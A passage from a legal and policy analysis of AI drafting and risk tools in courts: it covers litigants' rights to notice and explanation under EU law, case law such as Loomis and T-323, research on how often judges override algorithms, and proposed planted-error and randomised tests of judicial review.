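Article 26 does not require courts to notify companies, or people whose cases involve only lower-risk tools. For example, it would not oblige a court to mention its transcription software, even if the software turned "I did not sign" into "I did sign" and the error could decide the case.

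Defendants in criminal cases may be told less than tenants or debtors in civil cases. When a high-risk system is used for law enforcement, Article 13 of the Law Enforcement Directive applies instead, and it lets member states delay or restrict information, for example to protect an investigation. This exception could apply to criminal courts too, because the Commission's draft guidelines also count them as law enforcement authorities.

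The duty starts on 2 December 2027, and for many older tools not until 2030. The law firm Steptoe notes that the Act's separate transparency rules, which require that people can tell when they are dealing with a chatbot, have generally applied since August 2026. These rules help someone who asks a court's chatbot about opening hours, but not a litigant who wants to know whether a judge used AI on their case.

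### The right to an explanation

Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer of a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies if the deployer based the decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law may make exceptions.

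The amended timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a court's tool as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Until then, litigants have the right under Article 86, but there is probably no system to which it applies. A lawyer could argue that the right already covers any tool that matches a use listed in Annex III.

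Two phrases in Article 86 also fit courts badly. The right to an explanation covers decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of an AI system, but a court could answer that the judge relied on the file instead, and the litigant would need the explanation to find out whether that was true. The decision must also be "taken by the deployer". If the justice ministry is the deployer, it did not take the decision, and the judge who did may not be the deployer.

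The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) wants explanations under Article 86 to enable people to challenge AI decisions effectively. Telling a litigant only that the judge used a drafting tool and reviewed its output would not meet that standard.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, gives a better idea of what a useful explanation contains, although it concerns the GDPR. A mobile phone operator refused CK a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained the assessment properly. CK was still trying to enforce that ruling when the case reached the Court of Justice.

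The company had told CK that it gave certain personal data "equal weighting". The Viennese court handling the enforcement suspected that this was untrue, because the information suggested that CK was creditworthy but the company had assessed CK as not creditworthy. The court's expert wanted the company to disclose its formula, CK's value for each factor and a list of scores from the surrounding twelve months.

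The Court of Justice required an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", in a form CK could understand. Neither a formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Telling CK how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough.

The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that a language model makes up when asked. A court would do better to run the case through the model again with one fact changed, and to repeat this several times if the output varies between runs.

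Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. Under the judgment, a company that does so must give the protected information to the competent authority or court, which then weighs the interests in that case. National law cannot impose a general rule denying access to trade secrets. When the dispute concerns a court's own tool, another court or a supervisory body inside the judiciary would probably have to weigh the interests, since data protection authorities are not allowed to supervise judicial work.

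The judgment interprets a right that applies to decisions made without genuine human involvement, which Article 22 of the GDPR covers. A litigant whose judge examined the draft has to rely on Article 86 of the AI Act instead. Since litigants usually can't tell whether the judge examined the draft, they should invoke both articles.

### The AI convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. Article 14 requires states to provide remedies for human rights violations that result from AI. Affected people must get enough information to contest a decision that AI made or substantially informed and, where relevant and appropriate, the use of the system itself. Article 15 also requires effective procedural safeguards where a system significantly affects human rights.

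A right to contest the use of a system comes closer to the Charter's right to object than anything in EU law does. It is still weaker than a right to refuse, because an authority could hear the objection and reject it.

The convention was not in force in autumn 2026. An October copy of the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories, of which only the EU had ratified. For the convention to take effect, five signatories must ratify it, including three member states of the Council of Europe (the EU is not one), and then at least three months must pass. Even if the four missing ratifications arrived in December 2026, the convention could not take effect before April 2027.

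The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI could matter most outside the EU, where the AI Act does not bind courts. Fifteen of the nineteen Council of Europe members outside the EU have signed it, including Switzerland and Ukraine but not Türkiye.

### The missing right to refuse

The table sets the Charter's demands beside the closest binding rules.

| What the Charter gives litigants | Closest binding rule | What is missing |
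|---|---|---|
| To know whether the tool's solution is binding | Article 86 of the AI Act, on request | Information before the decision |
| To know the other options | None specific to AI | The whole demand |
| To know of their right to legal advice and a court | Article 6 of the Convention guarantees access to a court | A duty to mention these rights when AI is in use |
| To know that AI has processed the case | Article 26(11) of the AI Act, from December 2027 | Companies and lower-risk tools |
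| To object and have a court hear the case directly | Article 22 of the GDPR, for solely automated decisions | A right to refuse tools that assist a judge |

The last gap, the lack of a right to refuse, is the most serious because a litigant who receives notice may be unable to act on it. The right to a judge under Article 6 of the Convention does not expressly include a right to one who works without software.

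Article 21 of the GDPR gives people a limited right to object when a public body processes their data for a task in the public interest. The objection must be based on their particular situation, so a general dislike of AI is not enough. The body may continue if it has compelling grounds, and a court with a backlog would probably claim to have them. National law can also restrict this right to protect judicial proceedings.

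An absolute right to refuse would have drawbacks. The other party may want the quicker procedure, as a landlord waiting for rent might. Some litigants would object only to cause delay. The right would also be little use to anyone who needed a quick decision if refusing meant waiting eight months longer.

A court could take a more modest step without waiting for legislation by promising to consider litigants' requests that the judge opt out of the tool's suggestions, as CEPEJ's guidelines allow. The opt-out should be automatic in cases involving someone's liberty or a child, since CEPEJ already limits generative AI to technical support in those cases.

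### Naming the parts that AI helped to write

Paragraph 61 of the 2025 guidelines goes further than the AI Act. Courts should document any use of generative AI in judicial decision-making, and parties have the right to know "which elements of a judicial resolution" it assisted. Under paragraphs 69 and 70, automated systems should not hinder access to remedies, a person must review AI-assisted decisions, and there should be specific procedures for challenging "AI-influenced" ones. None of this is binding, and a court that doesn't disclose its use of AI faces no penalty. Yet CEPEJ wants procedural rules to require parties to disclose their own use of AI, with sanctions if they don't.

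One objection to paragraph 61 rests on the secrecy of deliberation, which many European countries protect by law so that judges can think freely and change their minds. A judge's prompts could reveal that thinking. "Give me the best argument for rejecting the tenant's defence" might be a fair test of a provisional view, but it would look like prejudice to the tenant. Courts also don't tell parties which paragraphs of a judgment a clerk drafted.

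The comparison with clerks is strong, but a faulty tool can repeat the same error in hundreds of cases, and disclosure helps the people in those cases discover it. Secrecy also concerns the judge more than the tool, so a court can reveal that software summarised the file, and which documents it processed, without revealing what the judge thought of the summary.

The guidelines also call for all parties to have equal access to AI-generated outputs. Sharing a draft judgment would clearly conflict with the secrecy of deliberation. Access makes good sense for chronologies, translations and summaries of the evidence, because the parties could correct them before the judge relies on them.

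The practical objection to disclosure is harder to answer. A judge may search with one tool, summarise with another, accept a draft paragraph and rewrite it several times. By then nobody can say which sentences came from the software. A court could avoid the problem by printing "AI may have assisted with this decision" on every judgment, but that would not tell litigants whether or how AI was used in their case.

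Disclosing what the tool did would be more workable than disclosing which words it wrote. In the judgment, the court could name the tool and state whether it summarised the evidence, selected the legal sources, or proposed the result or the reasons. The court need not mention spelling corrections. In decided cases, courts have been slow to overturn a ruling merely because AI played a part, so judges have little reason to hide their use of it. Some will still worry that disclosure invites appeals, and a few may hide their use of AI to avoid them.

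### Loomis and T-323

In the Wisconsin Supreme Court case *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the defendant knew that the sentencing court had used software because the judge mentioned it at sentencing. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The sentencing report included three scores from COMPAS, the tool that rates the risk of reoffending, and all were high. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone went to prison.

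The judge nevertheless cited the risk assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, in ruling out probation. The two sentences came to eleven years, six of them in initial confinement. Loomis argued that using the scores violated due process because the company's secrecy prevented any check on their accuracy, and because the scores described groups instead of the individual and took gender into account. An expert testified that the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin or from another state.

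The Supreme Court ruled against Loomis. It allowed judges to consider the scores within limits, and found that the score had not determined his sentence because other independent factors supported it. It also required future scores to carry warnings, according to ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016). The law professor Christopher Slobogin doubted that judges could follow such instructions in practice, and told ProPublica that a high score would still make a minimum sentence much less likely. Freeman (2016) argued in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court had failed to protect due process.

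The weakest part of the reasoning in Loomis is the evidence that the score made no difference. The sentencing judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without it. A judge can sincerely believe this and be wrong, and a defendant has almost no way to disprove it. Under Wisconsin law, Loomis had to prove reliance on an improper factor by clear and convincing evidence. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice relied on what banks did with low scores in almost all cases. Statistics about a court's practice would be better evidence than a judge's recollection.

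The Corte Constitucional de Colombia's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) examined whether a judge or a machine had decided an autistic child's case. The child's mother wanted the health insurer to waive co-payments and pay for transport to therapy. The child won at first instance, and an appeal judge upheld the decision in January 2023, copying answers from ChatGPT 3.5 into the ruling.

The Constitutional Court found no violation of due process. The appeal judge had put questions to ChatGPT only after setting out a position, the constitutional rules and a precedent with the same facts, and then resolving the case. The judge had also entered no personal data. The court still found that the judge had not fully met the standards of transparency and responsibility. It set out twelve principles for the courts, including human control, and ordered the judiciary's governing council to issue guidance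 within four months.

Judges may not write the parts of a text in the order they appear. A judge could ask ChatGPT for the answer in the morning, write the legal analysis in the afternoon and paste the chat at the end. The Colombian approach works only if judges are honest about the sequence, so a dated note of the judge's provisional view would be more convincing.

The courts in Wisconsin and Colombia upheld the rulings once they were satisfied that the judge had independent reasons. Neither case binds a European court, but both show that a litigant needs to prove more than the use of AI.

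### A tenant's four steps

Suppose it is March 2028 and the AI Act's duties cover the tool in Moreau's court. A landlord claims €4,200 in unpaid rent from a tenant, Novak, and wants to evict him or her. Novak had reported broken heating by email in November. The tool's draft omits the email, and Moreau, with sixty drafts to review, is likely to overlook it.

Novak first receives a notice with the landlord's claim. If the notice read "The court uses a high-risk AI system in this case", it would probably comply with Article 26 of the AI Act. To satisfy the Charter as well, it would need only a few more sentences: "The software prepares a draft order. The judge is not bound by the draft and will decide your case. You may ask the judge to work without the software by writing to the registry before 20 March. You have the right to legal advice."

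Novak then objects to the tool by letter. The judge does not have to agree, so the letter should also state that Novak reported the fault, give the date of the email and attach a copy. This directs Moreau to the evidence whether or not the tool stays in use, and Novak can later use the letter to prove that the court had the email.

Moreau signs the draft anyway, and the order states that Novak never complained. Novak now asks for an explanation under Article 86 and the GDPR. A general question will probably get a general answer, so Novak should ask whether the tool proposed the result, whether it processed the email, and whether processing the email would have changed the draft. If the logs record which documents the tool processed, the court can use them to answer the second question without disclosing Moreau's deliberations.

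Article 86 sets no deadline for the reply, and the time for an appeal is already running, so Novak should appeal without waiting. The main ground should be the ordinary one that the judge ignored a document contradicting the order, which an appeal court can check against the file in a few minutes. The tool's role is a useful second ground because it explains how the mistake happened and makes it harder for Moreau to say, as the judge in Wisconsin did, that the result would have been the same anyway.

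Some countries restrict appeals in small cases, and other tenants may never learn why they lost. If the court discovers in September that the tool has been missing emails since January, Article 26 may require it to inform the provider and the market surveillance authority, but not the tenants. The specific remedy that CEPEJ recommends could fill this gap. Under it, the court would write to everyone whose order relied on an affected draft, and national law would let them reopen the case even after the appeal deadline.

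## Testing whether the control is real

A court usually learns that a judge missed a tool's error when a litigant appeals, and many litigants never appeal. The court can find out sooner by testing how its judges treat the tool's outputs. Research on judges and algorithms helps in designing such tests, although most of it is about risk scores in American criminal courts and very little is about draft judgments.

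### How often judges depart from a score

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi divide the research into three questions, which are whether a tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether judges decide better when they have it. Human control depends mostly on the third. Besides the modest effects mentioned above, they found that judges often override the scores, and they found no sign that judges use them as a shortcut. In one laboratory experiment, participants changed their prediction after seeing the algorithm's advice in only 7% of cases. An analysis of 22 observational studies found small falls in incarceration and reoffending after courts adopted risk tools, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

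The tools are only moderately accurate. Six American pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a common measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so a judge who sets aside a tool's assessment is not necessarily careless.

In July 2002, Virginia introduced a statewide risk score for sentencing non-violent offenders. A probation officer or prosecutor filled in a worksheet and ticked a box if the defendant's score was low enough for an alternative to prison or jail. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it, who were much alike except for the tick. Those with the tick were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score clearly influenced judges, but fewer than half of the defendants with a tick got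 the alternative, and its influence seemed to fade over time.

Kentucky's judges departed from their tool even more often. A 2011 law recommended that they release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, a sum a defendant must pay to stay out of jail until trial. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, which presents research by Stevenson and Doleac (2018), calculates that full compliance would have raised the release rate for these defendants by 37 percentage points. The rate rose by 4 points, from 63% to 67%. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the initial effect had disappeared, according to The Intercept (2020).

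Before-and-after comparisons can mislead, because other things change at the same time. A randomised trial avoids this by randomly selecting the cases in which the judge sees the score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. A local formula turns the ratings into a recommendation for or against cash bail. A court employee numbered the cases as they arrived, and the number determined whether the judge saw the assessment.

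Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of these cases. When judges saw the recommendation, their decisions matched it 75.5% of the time. That looks like a good deal of deference until one sees the other half of the trial, where judges who had not seen the recommendation matched it 69.9% of the time. Seeing it added only 5.6 points. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the rate for judges who saw it, but that is the figure for those who did not.)

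A second trial of the same assessment covered 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Judges there decide on paper, without a hearing, which is closer to reviewing an AI draft. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges required cash bail against a recommendation of release in 52.7% of all cases when they had not seen the recommendation, and in 46.1% when they had. Among only the cases where the tool recommended release, the shares are about 80% and 72%.

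Judges who disagreed with the tool were usually more lenient in Wisconsin and much harsher in Utah. A court should be wary of treating another court's override rate as "normal", even if both use the same software.

### What overriding did to accuracy and disparity

It is hard to tell whether an override was right, because if a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe what that person would have done if released. The Wisconsin trial partly solves this problem, because random assignment made the cases with and without the assessment comparable. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore compare judges' error rates in the two groups, even though they could not measure either rate exactly.

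They found no difference. They also estimated that if the court had simply followed the tool, without letting judges depart from it, it would have made more mistakes than the judges did about missed court dates and new violent crime. The extra mistakes would largely have been demands for cash from people who would have caused no trouble.

The evidence from Virginia is less clear. The score did not change the overall incarceration of non-violent offenders, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it reduced reoffending. One reason was that judges were lenient towards young defendants, who had higher risk scores. This leniency was probably deliberate, since courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. With the score in use, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. It would have risen by 15 if judges had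 always followed the recommendations. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but led to longer sentences for the young.

Judges can also discriminate when they override a score. Virginia's score had no detectable effect on racial disparities across the state, but the disparities grew in the courts that responded to it most. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. The Intercept reports that judges in Kentucky were more likely to override a moderate rating and set cash bail if the defendant was Black.

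Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe a study of 62 bail judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm. Those judges paid attention to aggravating circumstances and violent charges. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. To tell the two groups apart, someone has to look at what the judges changed and for whom, because counting overrides would not separate them.

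### Why some officials defer more

Two Spanish systems seem to show the opposite pattern. RisCanvi rates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, and VioGén helps the police rate the danger to women who have reported violence by a partner. Officials reportedly change the result in only a few per cent of cases. A court should get the underlying counts before drawing conclusions from that figure. It would also need to know how often the officials would have chosen the same rating without the software, since the Wisconsin judges' decisions matched the recommendation in seven cases out of ten when they had not seen it.

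If the difference is real, accountability may explain part of it. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a study of Kentucky judges by the economist Alex Albright. The judges had already been seeing risk ratings before the 2011 law, so only the recommendation was new. It covered defendants with a score of 13 but not those with 14. Decisions to require no money bail became 50% more frequent just below the cut-off and did not change just above it.

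The judges had learned nothing new about these defendants, so better prediction cannot explain the change. Albright argues that a visible mistake costs a judge less if the judge followed a recommendation, because the legislature shares the blame. (The 50% rise is compatible with the 4-point rise in releases. It is a relative increase from a low starting point, close to the cut-off, and some defendants gain release by paying bail.)

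The same reasoning suggests why a police officer might leave a risk rating alone. If the officer lowers it and the woman is attacked, the officer will have to explain the decision, so following the software is safer for the officer. Judges feel this pressure too. Several told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended.

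Status probably matters as well. Judges are independent and trained to reach their own view, whereas police and prison staff work in a hierarchy that may expect them to use the tool. Workload is another likely cause, and so is the extra effort it takes to reject a finished draft rather than a score. In both respects, a European judge with sixty drafts to review may be closer to the Spanish officials than to the judges in Wisconsin. None of these studies measures the causes separately, so this is an informed guess.

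### Judges who use generative AI

The largest experiment on judges and generative AI, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan into three groups. One group of 1,197 received JudgeGPT, a chatbot that searches Pakistani law and case law, and training on how to use it. Another 180 received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law instead of that training, and 182 took only the general course. The judges decided an average of 115 cases each per month.

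Districts with more judges who had the specific training resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the gain was about 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. The appeal rate did not rise. In the chat logs, nearly 60% of prompts were requests for information. In about a fifth, judges asked the tool to carry out something they had apparently already decided. In another fifth, they handed over substantive work, such as assessing what the right decision was or writing the reasons with little input from the judge. Specific training led judges to use the tool more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions, where it is more likely to invent answers.

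The results on speed and training are encouraging, but the main outcomes do not include whether judges noticed JudgeGPT's errors. Appeals are a weak substitute, because they cover less than a year after the first training and a litigant may not know that anything went wrong. Ratings of the written judgments' quality are also limited, because a well-written judgment can still overlook a document. A language model produced these ratings, and on a sample it agreed with experienced lawyers about 71% of the time, nearly as often as the lawyers agreed with each other.

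In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to decide a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Some versions portrayed the defendant more sympathetically, and some had a lower-court decision that conflicted with precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent. Sympathy for the defendant, though legally irrelevant, influenced the judges but not GPT-4o. The experiment does not show how a judge would treat a draft by GPT-4o, but it suggests that some overrides would make a draft worse, so a court should not count every change as a success for human control.

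No one has yet run the important experiment for European courts, in which judges would receive realistic drafts, some of them wrong, and researchers would count how many errors reached the final order. A court can run a small version itself.

### What an override rate can prove

An untested safeguard can do harm because people may trust an AI system more when a person is involved, even if that person changes nothing, as In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* points out. A tenant might accept a wrong order because a judge signed it. The override rate is the easiest thing for a court to measure, since the system can compare each draft with the signed version, but it is also easy to misread.

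Suppose a tool produces 1,000 drafts, of which 5% (50) are wrong, and judges change 2% (20). Even if every change corrected an error, 30 wrong drafts still became orders. The number may be higher, because some of the changes may have been stylistic or introduced an error into a correct draft.

The table keeps the override rate at 2% and varies the tool's error rate.

| Tool's error rate | Wrong drafts in 1,000 | Most the judges can have caught | Fewest they can have missed |
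|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2% | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 10% | 100 | 20 | 80 |

A 2% override rate is compatible with both excellent and very poor review, so a low rate cannot show how good the review is unless the tool's error rate is also known.

To estimate the error rate, the court can draw 200 of the tool's unedited drafts at random. An experienced judge decides each case from the file without seeing the draft, and a colleague then compares the decision with the draft. If 10 drafts are wrong, the best estimate is 5%, though the true rate could plausibly be from about 2.5% to 9%. Even at 2.5%, 1,000 drafts would contain 25 errors, and 20 changes would leave at least five errors uncorrected. This audit takes 40 hours at 12 minutes a file, the time assumed earlier for writing a payment order without the tool.

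A court with less time can limit its sample to the drafts that judges signed unchanged. In the example, at least 30 of those 980 were wrong, so a sample of 200 would turn up about six on average. This directly measures the errors that judges missed. The auditors will still disagree about some cases, so they should count only errors they can check against the file, such as a missed document, a wrong sum or a citation that does not support the text.

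### What review time can prove

The system's logs usually show when a judge opened a draft and when the judge signed it. A very short gap can be strong evidence that the judge signed the draft without properly reviewing it. For example, each of the eight-page drafts signed after forty seconds would have taken about ten minutes to read.

A long time proves much less, because the judge may have left the draft open during lunch. A short time can also have an innocent explanation if the log covers only the draft, since a judge who has read the file first, as Keller did, needs little time for the draft. The court should therefore measure the time spent on the whole case and record which documents the judge opened.

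Comparing the time judges spend across many cases is more informative than looking at the time spent on any one. If judges spend four minutes on both a simple claim and one with thirty attachments, they are probably working to the schedule rather than to the needs of the case.

### Planting errors

A planted-error test is the most direct way to find out whether judges catch mistakes. Judges review drafts from closed cases, some of which contain a known error. The errors should resemble those the tool really makes, because a test with thirty misspelt names would not show whether judges notice a missing email from a tenant.

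Even if the judges catch all 30 planted errors, their true miss rate could still be about 10%. Judges who miss one error in ten would have about a 4% chance of catching 30 in a row (0.9³⁰). At the usual 95% confidence, the court can therefore rule out only miss rates above about 10%.

If the judges miss none of the planted errors, the upper limit on their true miss rate is roughly three divided by the number of planted errors. A court therefore needs about 60 planted errors, with no misses, to show that the miss rate is below 5%, and about 300 to show that it is below 1%. If the judges miss three out of 30, the true rate could be as high as 24%.

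The miss rate is more useful when combined with the tool's error rate. If 5% of drafts are wrong and judges miss a tenth of the errors, the court issues five wrong orders per 1,000 cases. If a better tool gets only 1% of drafts wrong but judges check less carefully and miss half of the errors, the court still issues five, and litigants are no safer.

The test also needs correct drafts, because a judge who rejected everything would catch all 30 errors. A court could mix 30 faulty drafts with 120 correct ones and count how many of the correct ones the judges make worse. At nine minutes for a full review, 150 files take 22.5 hours, or 2.25 hours each if ten judges share them.

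Judges who know they are being tested will be more careful than in their ordinary work. They will also look harder if one draft in five is wrong than if one in a hundred is. The result therefore shows roughly the best they can do, so a poor result is more informative than a good one. The court can bring the test closer to ordinary work by using the normal screens and workload, since testing judges on ten files in a quiet room would reveal little about how they handle sixty in a day.

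### Comparing cases with and without the tool

Planted errors test whether judges catch mistakes, but they don't measure how much the drafts influence judges' other decisions. A court can measure that influence by copying the Wisconsin trial. The tool drafts an order in every suitable case, and the court randomly decides whether the judge may see it. If, for example, judges' orders match the drafts in 88% of cases when the drafts are hidden and 97% when they are visible, the nine-point difference is the drafts' influence.

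That influence may be good, as when a draft reminds a judge of a rule on interest, or bad, as when it causes the judge to overlook a defence. Auditors should therefore check a sample of decisions from both groups for errors, without knowing which judges saw a draft. The court should also compare the results for different kinds of litigant. If judges correct drafts mainly when a tenant has a lawyer, tenants without one are getting less human control.

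A judge who uses the tool on half of the cases may also start to decide the other half differently, for example by adopting the tool's usual structure. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Wisconsin data to simulate judges with various biases and examine how these biases change the effect a trial measures. Comparing whole courts or whole weeks would reduce the carry-over between cases but require more cases.

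Defendants in the Wisconsin trial did not know whether the judge had seen the assessment. European courts could not fully copy this, because from December 2027 a court using a high-risk tool will have to tell the people whose cases it affects, so some litigants will know which group they are in. This should matter little if the trial measures what judges overlook in documents the parties have already filed. Fairness is a bigger concern, because one group may get a quicker order than the other. Both groups still get a judge, though, and the court can keep urgent cases out of the trial.

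### Checklists or experiments

Most courts will want to use a checklist instead of an experiment, and for some questions a checklist is the right method. A court does not need an experiment to find out whether a judge has the file, can reject a draft and was trained on the particular tool. If any answer is no, the court already knows what to fix, and an experiment would only delay the fix.

A checklist is much less useful for showing whether judges use the means of control they have. Langer and colleagues add that, without concrete standards, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one. A court should therefore write down what counts as a failure before it runs a test. For example, it might decide to halve the number of drafts per session and test again if judges miss more than three of 30 planted errors.

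Langer and colleagues suggest running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. That seems too lenient for tools that draft judgments, because a checklist can give a clear result and still be wrong. It would make more sense to use a checklist for every tool and always add a planted-error test for drafting tools and for summaries that judges read instead of the file. The comparison with hidden drafts needs many more cases, so a regional or national body should run it for several courts together.

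An experiment can also help a court choose between remedies. One group of judges could see the draft immediately and another only after opening the main documents. If the first group catches 18 of 30 errors and the second catches 27, the court has a good reason to ask the supplier to withhold the draft until the judge has opened those documents.

Test results go out of date. Langer and colleagues mention software updates and staff changes as possible reasons to test again, but leave open how often. A court could repeat the planted-error test whenever the supplier replaces the language model, since the new model may make fewer but more convincing mistakes. Otherwise, it could repeat the test once a year.

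### Keeping the tests from doing harm

Monitoring how judges review drafts could threaten their independence, because figures that a court collects to test software could later be used to decide promotions. Something similar happened in Virginia, where the sentencing commission recorded whether sentences complied with the state's guidelines and published statewide compliance rates. From 2009, the legislature formally considered judges' compliance when deciding whether to reappoint them.

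The main safeguard is to make the figures unsuitable for assessing individual judges. In the test with ten judges, each sees only three planted errors. A judge who misses one error in ten has a 73% chance of catching all three, so the score is almost useless as a measure of that judge. The protections suggested earlier for an oversight body should also apply to the tests, including reporting only group figures and keeping results out of promotion and discipline decisions. The court should also let judges see their own results privately, and delete the link to their names once the analysis is finished.

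A group average will partly hide a judge who never reads anything, so the court will have to rely on appeals, complaints and the ordinary disciplinary procedure to find that judge. This is acceptable because judges who fear the tests will learn to pass them, and the tests are meant to show whether the working arrangements are sound.

A planted error must never reach a party, so the test has to stay out of live cases, as Spain's AI supervisor advises. A court can add practical barriers:

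- It uses only closed cases whose appeal deadlines have passed, and removes the names.
- It runs the test on a separate copy of the system that cannot send documents or apply a valid signature.
- It gives every test file a number that the real registry would reject.
- It keeps the altered drafts out of any database that the tool searches, so that a planted error cannot turn up later as a precedent.

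To learn about live cases, the court can have a second reader check a random sample of orders after the judge has signed them but before they go out. The errors in that sample are ones the tool itself made, and the second reader can return the affected orders to the judge in time to correct them. The reader should point to the overlooked document and leave the decision to the judge.

Setting targets for how often judges override the tool's drafts would distort judging. Suppose a court president reads that low override rates are suspicious and asks judges to change at least 2% of drafts. If the supplier then improves the tool so that only five drafts in 1,000 are wrong, judges who catch all five would also have to alter 15 correct ones to reach the target. A maximum would be just as bad, because a judge who had reached it would have to sign the next wrong draft.

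The court should therefore not set a target for raising or lowering the override rate, and should never publish that rate without the tool's estimated error rate beside it. A sudden change is a reason to read some files. If overrides fall from 4% to 1% in three months, the supplier may have fixed a fault or the judges may have stopped checking, and reading a sample of unchanged drafts will usually show which.
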